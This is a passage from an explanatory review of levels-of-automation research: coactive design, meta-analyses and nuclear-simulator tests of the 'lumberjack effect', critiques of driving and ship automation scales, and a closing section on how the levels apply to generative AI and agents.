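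Sheridan defended the scale in his commentary by saying that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga's 2020 critique of the driving scale). According to EE World Online, he also argued that a science of function allocation for system design "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". If he is right, critics who attack the levels as a design method are attacking something he never proposed, and Kaber's detailed tables are probably a waste of effort.

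This fits the 1978 report better than the 2000 framework. Readers had some reason to take that framework for a design method, since Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had offered it as a basis for deciding what to automate.

### A robot planning its footsteps

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich proposed replacing levels with coactive design, a method that starts from interdependence, or how people and machines rely on each other in joint work. Johnson and colleagues had introduced the method in 2011. The three authors' 2018 example was a humanoid robot planning its footsteps.

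If the robot has to cross a pile of rubble while an operator watches from a distance, a level scale gives the designer a list of options. The robot could offer several paths (Level 3), suggest one (Level 4), walk it once the operator approves (Level 5), or start walking unless the operator objects in time (Level 6). The list is useful because each option requires different software, and a designer who had never seen the list might overlook one.

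Now suppose the designer picks Level 5. The operator has to approve a path, and the scale doesn't say what she needs in order to judge it. Coactive design asks about three properties, which *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey, explains briefly. Observability is whether each partner can see what the other is doing and planning. Predictability comes from the model each has of the other, which lets them anticipate what happens next. Directability is whether one can exert control over the other. For the rubble, the three questions might separate two interfaces like this:

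| Property | A bare Level 5 interface | A fuller Level 5 interface |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A message that the robot has found a path | Every planned footprint, drawn on an image of the rubble |
| Predictability | Nothing about what happens if a brick shifts | A preview of the walk, marking where the robot will stop and ask |
| Directability | Buttons to approve or reject the whole path | The operator can move one footprint and keep the others |

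Both robots wait for approval, so both are at Level 5. With the bare interface, the operator can only trust the robot or refuse to let it move. The fuller one lets her see that the seventh footprint is on a loose slab and move that footprint a few inches. The scale has no good place for this corrected plan, in which the robot chose most of the steps and the operator chose one. The operator may also need to tell the robot that the slab is loose, or it will choose the same spot again on the way back.

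Designers chart these relationships for each part of the task, choose which ones to support, build them, then evaluate and revise the result. The level of automation still matters, since somebody has to decide whether the robot waits. Kaber notes that the method also requires information about what each agent can do and how the work will proceed. This seems similar to the problem Price described, but it is more manageable here because a team can test its own robot and operators. However, the findings may not carry over to another robot.

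The main evidence on whether the method produces better designs is from the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for disaster robots. A team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich worked, used coactive design for its operator interface. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis that uses the method for its interfaces, cites a later analysis that explains how the method led to the team's success.

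This shows that engineers can use the method on a real robot under pressure, which the drilling group didn't manage with levels. But a team can do well because of its walking software, its operators or its luck, and a contest between teams doesn't separate these causes. A fair test would give several design groups the same robot and time, have some work from levels and others from interdependence, and compare how well operators do with the resulting designs. Even a designer convinced by the method has to guess how much observability, predictability and directability a given task needs, which the 2019 survey treats as an open question.

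### What the others proposed

The remaining commentaries mostly add something to levels or look beyond them. Miller and Naikar wanted people and machines to divide work as they go. Miller proposed shared mental models that let them negotiate tasks, and Naikar proposed mapping who can do each task as well as who does it now. To widen the analysis, Burns combined a study of the work itself with the degree of automation, and Lee mapped the network of other people and machines around the system. Cummings and Kirlik started from human thinking. Cummings saw no use for levels beyond classification and would decide what to automate by the expertise a task needs and the uncertainty involved. Kirlik would design interfaces around the shortcuts that operators develop on the job.

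By 2019, Kaber was treating most of these proposals as tools for different phases of a project. In his timeline, designers use the original levels at the concept stage to identify feasible ways of sharing the work and estimate their effects. They use coactive design from the detailed design stage through testing and operation. Kaber's placement of the original levels roughly matched Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier statement that engineers may find that levels do not survive "beyond the conceptual design phase". They still disagreed about his more detailed version of the levels, which he placed in the next phase, with projected outcomes drawn from older systems or benchmarks.

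## Whether levels predict performance, and where they are still used, 2014 to 2026

Of the forecasts, Jamieson and Skraaning most doubted the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. If it holds, nurses with a highly automated infusion pump will do better than nurses with a simple one while both pumps work, and worse once the pumps fail. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* gives the usual explanation, a loss of situation awareness.

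To test this across different machines, researchers rank them by degree of automation, which increases with higher levels and later stages. The ranking works unless one machine has a higher level of automation and the other automates a later stage.

### Eighteen experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main test, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The 2014 team ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

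They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Tau is the number of pairs of conditions that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Suppose nurses do significantly better with the most automated of three pumps, but about equally well with the other two. Two pairs are in the same order, none are in opposite orders and one is tied, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about .82.

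The team then averaged the taus for each measure:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −.337 |
| Workload | 12 | −.242 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, since lower workload counts as a benefit. The result for routine performance is the most secure. The workload correlation did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the situation awareness correlation only just did. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and showed no clear change in four.

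The method also records the direction of an effect but not its size. An experiment with two conditions is given a tau of 1 or −1 if the difference is significant, however small, and 0 if it isn't. A hospital therefore can't work out from −.337 how many more wrong doses its nurses would miss. A zero may mean that automation made no difference, or that the experiment had too few participants to detect one.

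The most useful finding for designers came from six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Moving from the first to the second correlated with better routine performance (.68) but worse performance after a failure (−.90). People who still choose the action themselves probably stay more involved and are therefore readier to take over. The team advised designers who worry about failures to leave operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They also doubted that a medium degree of automation is generally best, because each increase seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk.

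This is the closest the research has come to a design rule, but the evidence is thin. Most of the six experiments did not measure how people performed after a complete breakdown, and the figure of −.90 appears to rest on the two that did.

### Four studies without students

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments used non-students. Two of these tested military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on a futuristic task that only partly matched their experience. That left one study of air traffic controllers and one of airline pilots. More automation went with better routine performance among the pilots and worse performance in one of the military studies. The other two studies found no significant effects.

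They concluded that there was little evidence for the predictions in complex work. That is fair, but there was little evidence against the failure prediction either. Of the four studies, only the one with controllers measured performance after a failure. The samples were also small, with six participants in one of the military studies and three at each level in the other.

*Impact of Automation* adds some evidence from outside the meta-analysis. Balfe et al. had experts work at three realistic levels of automation in a complex simulation. They report that the results confirm some laboratory findings, though apparently not all of them carry over to experts.

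### Inside the nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning's scepticism came largely from research on simulated nuclear plants. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four older studies, two exploratory and two controlled.

A 1998 study used six realistic scenarios that two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to verify the classifications using records of how often and how long the plant's automatic devices were active, and how often operators replaced them with manual actions. They tried several indexes, including the number of automatic actions minus the number of manual replacements, and the same calculation with durations. None of the indexes reproduced the experts' classification, and they disagreed so much that almost any level was possible depending on which index was used.

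Suppose one controller regulates the temperature for an hour while an operator makes ten adjustments of a few seconds each. The hour is almost entirely automated if measured by duration but mostly manual if measured by number of actions, and neither index is obviously the right one.

This problem is more basic than a failed forecast, because researchers can't test whether high automation harms performance unless they agree which scenarios are highly automated. But it applies mainly to long stretches of work, since it is usually clear whether the automation needs the operator's approval to move a particular valve.

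In the second exploratory study, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators supported it when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They narrowed these down to 17 probable cases, had experts examine each one, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But all the crews worked with high automation, so the study can't show whether they would have done better with less automation.

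The two controlled experiments, both from 2002, varied how much of an operating procedure a computer carried out. In the first, participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures during normal operation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation had no significant effect on their situation awareness, workload or how they dealt with failures. But the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures.

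The second was a better test, with licensed crews in a full-scale simulation. Jamieson and Skraaning published it as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019; in print 2020). Eight crews each worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. In each scenario, a relief valve stuck open during a test of the pressure relief system, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. A further disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown then exposed the same fault again.

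Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance after the failure did not appear.

### What had failed?

The most important of the five objections from Wickens and colleagues was that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, while the software that guided the crew through the procedure kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself stops working or gives bad advice. On this reading, the experiment tested whether automation helps people manage faults in the plant, and a finding that it did no harm, or even helped, would not contradict the hypothesis.

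Their second important objection was that the crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. With more automation, operators reported poorer cooperation with the system and more trouble staying in the loop. The effects were fairly large, and Jamieson and Skraaning marked them as support for the hypothesis in their own slides. They later replied that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar technology or a dislike of automation. That is possible, but experienced operators may also notice that they are near their limits before their performance gets worse. The ratings are a reason to keep looking for an effect, but they don't show that one occurred.

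Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This criticism seriously weakens the most striking result, but it does not explain why performance after the failure stayed the same.

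The remaining two objections were that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the experiment measured performance after the failure but not routine performance. It could therefore test only half of the supposed trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), defending their sceptical conclusions and continuing to warn designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. They had also added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if one exists, at 94 per cent. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the analysis could have missed a small one.

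### The 2024 exchange

In a 2024 paper, Skraaning and Jamieson challenged the idea that automation has failed only when its own software breaks. They distinguished a fault inside the automation from a systemic failure, in which the automation works as designed but something connected to it goes wrong. In the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, the automatic throttle followed its program but cut engine power during the approach because of a faulty altimeter reading. Skraaning and Jamieson put breakdowns in communication between people and automation in a separate category.

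The stuck valve in the nuclear experiment had a similar effect, because it kept the automated procedure from moving on to its next step. Endsley, otherwise one of the experiment's harshest critics, agreed that this was a realistic kind of failure. Wickens and colleagues are still right that the experiment did not test what happens when the software gives bad advice, but a designer who wants to know how crews will cope with real failures has to consider both kinds.

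Researchers have rarely studied the systemic kind. Kanaan and Donmez responded to the paper by reviewing 164 studies of automated driving, and found only two that had included one.

Endsley accepted the other four objections and added several of her own. She argued that after the first stuck valve, crews were unlikely to be surprised by another. They filled in the questionnaire at the end, when they might already have worked out what had happened. The displays might also have been good enough to keep them in the loop. More generally, she argued that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few studies that do not find it do not refute it.

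Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that the crews had handled several problems at once. They also pointed out that the lumberjack model contains no exceptions for good displays or particular kinds of task. Its defenders could either show that it holds in realistic settings or change it.

This last reply is persuasive, because if a good display can remove the harm, the degree of automation alone isn't enough to predict it. Endsley's model already includes displays, so her defence works better for that model than for the lumberjack effect.

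Endsley's best evidence that professionals, and not only students in laboratories, fall out of the loop came from aviation. In a list of 26 accidents and incidents involving automation, she classified 58 per cent as cases of lost awareness. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which pilots recovered, so it can't show how the risk changes as the degree of automation rises.

### When the simpler aid fails

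Shayne Loft, another commentator in 2024, noted that most experiments include several failures in one session, although people usually get better at detecting failures after the first. Loft and three colleagues then ran an air traffic control experiment in which the automation failed only once. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants one or both of two aids. The simpler aid highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close to each other, but participants had to resolve the conflicts themselves. The more automated aid resolved conflicts by itself.

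When only the more automated aid failed, participants who also had working highlights noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those without them. Their rate of missed failures was 8 percentage points lower. So a simple aid can help people supervise a more automated one.

The other results are harder to fit with the lumberjack effect. Participants who had only the highlights, and lost them, missed the failure 42 percentage points more often than participants who had only the automatic resolution and lost that. When both aids failed together, the miss rate was 15 points higher than when the automatic resolution failed on its own.

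Bowden and colleagues suggest that people relied on the highlights to tell them where to look. A controller used to seeing every conflict in colour may never examine a conflicting pair of aircraft that is left uncoloured. In this experiment, performance dropped more when the lower degree of automation failed than when the higher one did, because the failure of the lower one also removed the cue that people needed to notice it.

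This is compatible with the earlier finding about the boundary between analysis and action, because the 2014 meta-analysis measured how well people did a task after they had to take it over from the automation, while Bowden and colleagues measured whether people noticed a failure. But a designer who chooses the simpler aid because it has a lower degree of automation could make failures harder to detect.

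### Cars and ships

The driving scale is still used despite these criticisms, perhaps because people use it mainly for description. J3016, the SAE standard that contains the scale, leaves out many features that affect safety. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the 2016 edition excluded active safety and driver assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance. Two cars without any other automation would both be at Level 0, even if only one of them could brake by itself to avoid a pedestrian.

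Excluding emergency braking makes sense for a scale that classifies who does the continuous driving, since emergency braking takes over only for a moment. But the exclusion makes the level a poor guide to how safe a car is or how much its software can intervene. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such a simplified scheme could support design specifications and regulation.

Canellas and Haga went further in 2020, arguing that the US road safety regulator NHTSA's use of the levels was a liability for automated vehicles. They criticized a regulator's reliance on the scale, so their objection is strongest against prescriptive use. NHTSA's public summary still explains automated driving through the same levels. A short scale has an advantage for that purpose because drivers need to know whether to keep watching the road, which is largely the difference between Level 2 and Level 3.

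*Designing by Degree* uses levels as a shared language for designing uncrewed surface vessels. Experts reviewed three patterns for dividing the work. One delegated tasks at a uniform level, another delegated goals at a uniform level, and the third used different levels at different stages of a decision. The experts thought the third pattern best matched operational, regulatory and technological conditions.

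This answers the complaint that levels force a designer to give a whole vehicle one number. A ship might identify other vessels by itself, but propose a change of course and wait for a person to approve it. The experts' preference is evidence that levels can help people discuss a design, which is a more modest use than predicting performance. It doesn't show that crews would perform better with the mixed pattern.

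### Generative AI and agents

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, apply the four stages to AI systems that produce text and other complete pieces of work, which they say automate all four at once. They consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds for these systems, because earlier researchers studied trained operators doing a limited range of tasks, while most users of these systems are untrained and can ask for help with almost anything.

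This is compatible with Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that the experiments relied on students, because those students had usually practised the laboratory task, if only for a few hours, and knew what the automation was for. The evidence is therefore weak both for professionals with years of experience and for members of the public with none.

Pak and colleagues also describe the fourth stage as specifying an action, whereas the 2000 framework described it as carrying the action out. The change matters for AI agents, which can use other software as well as write text. A chatbot that drafts an email specifies an action, but the user still has to send the email. An agent might send it without the user. If both count as automating all four stages, the description leaves out the difference the user probably cares about most.

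The old ten levels do capture that difference. An agent that shows the email and waits for approval is at Level 5, and one that sends it and then tells the user is at Level 7. As with the infusion pump, the level doesn't determine whether the user will notice a mistake. Someone who has approved forty good emails may not read the next one closely, and highlighting an unusual recipient could help more than asking for approval again. Like the military's drones, an agent can also work at several levels during the same job, for instance by searching files freely but asking before deleting one.
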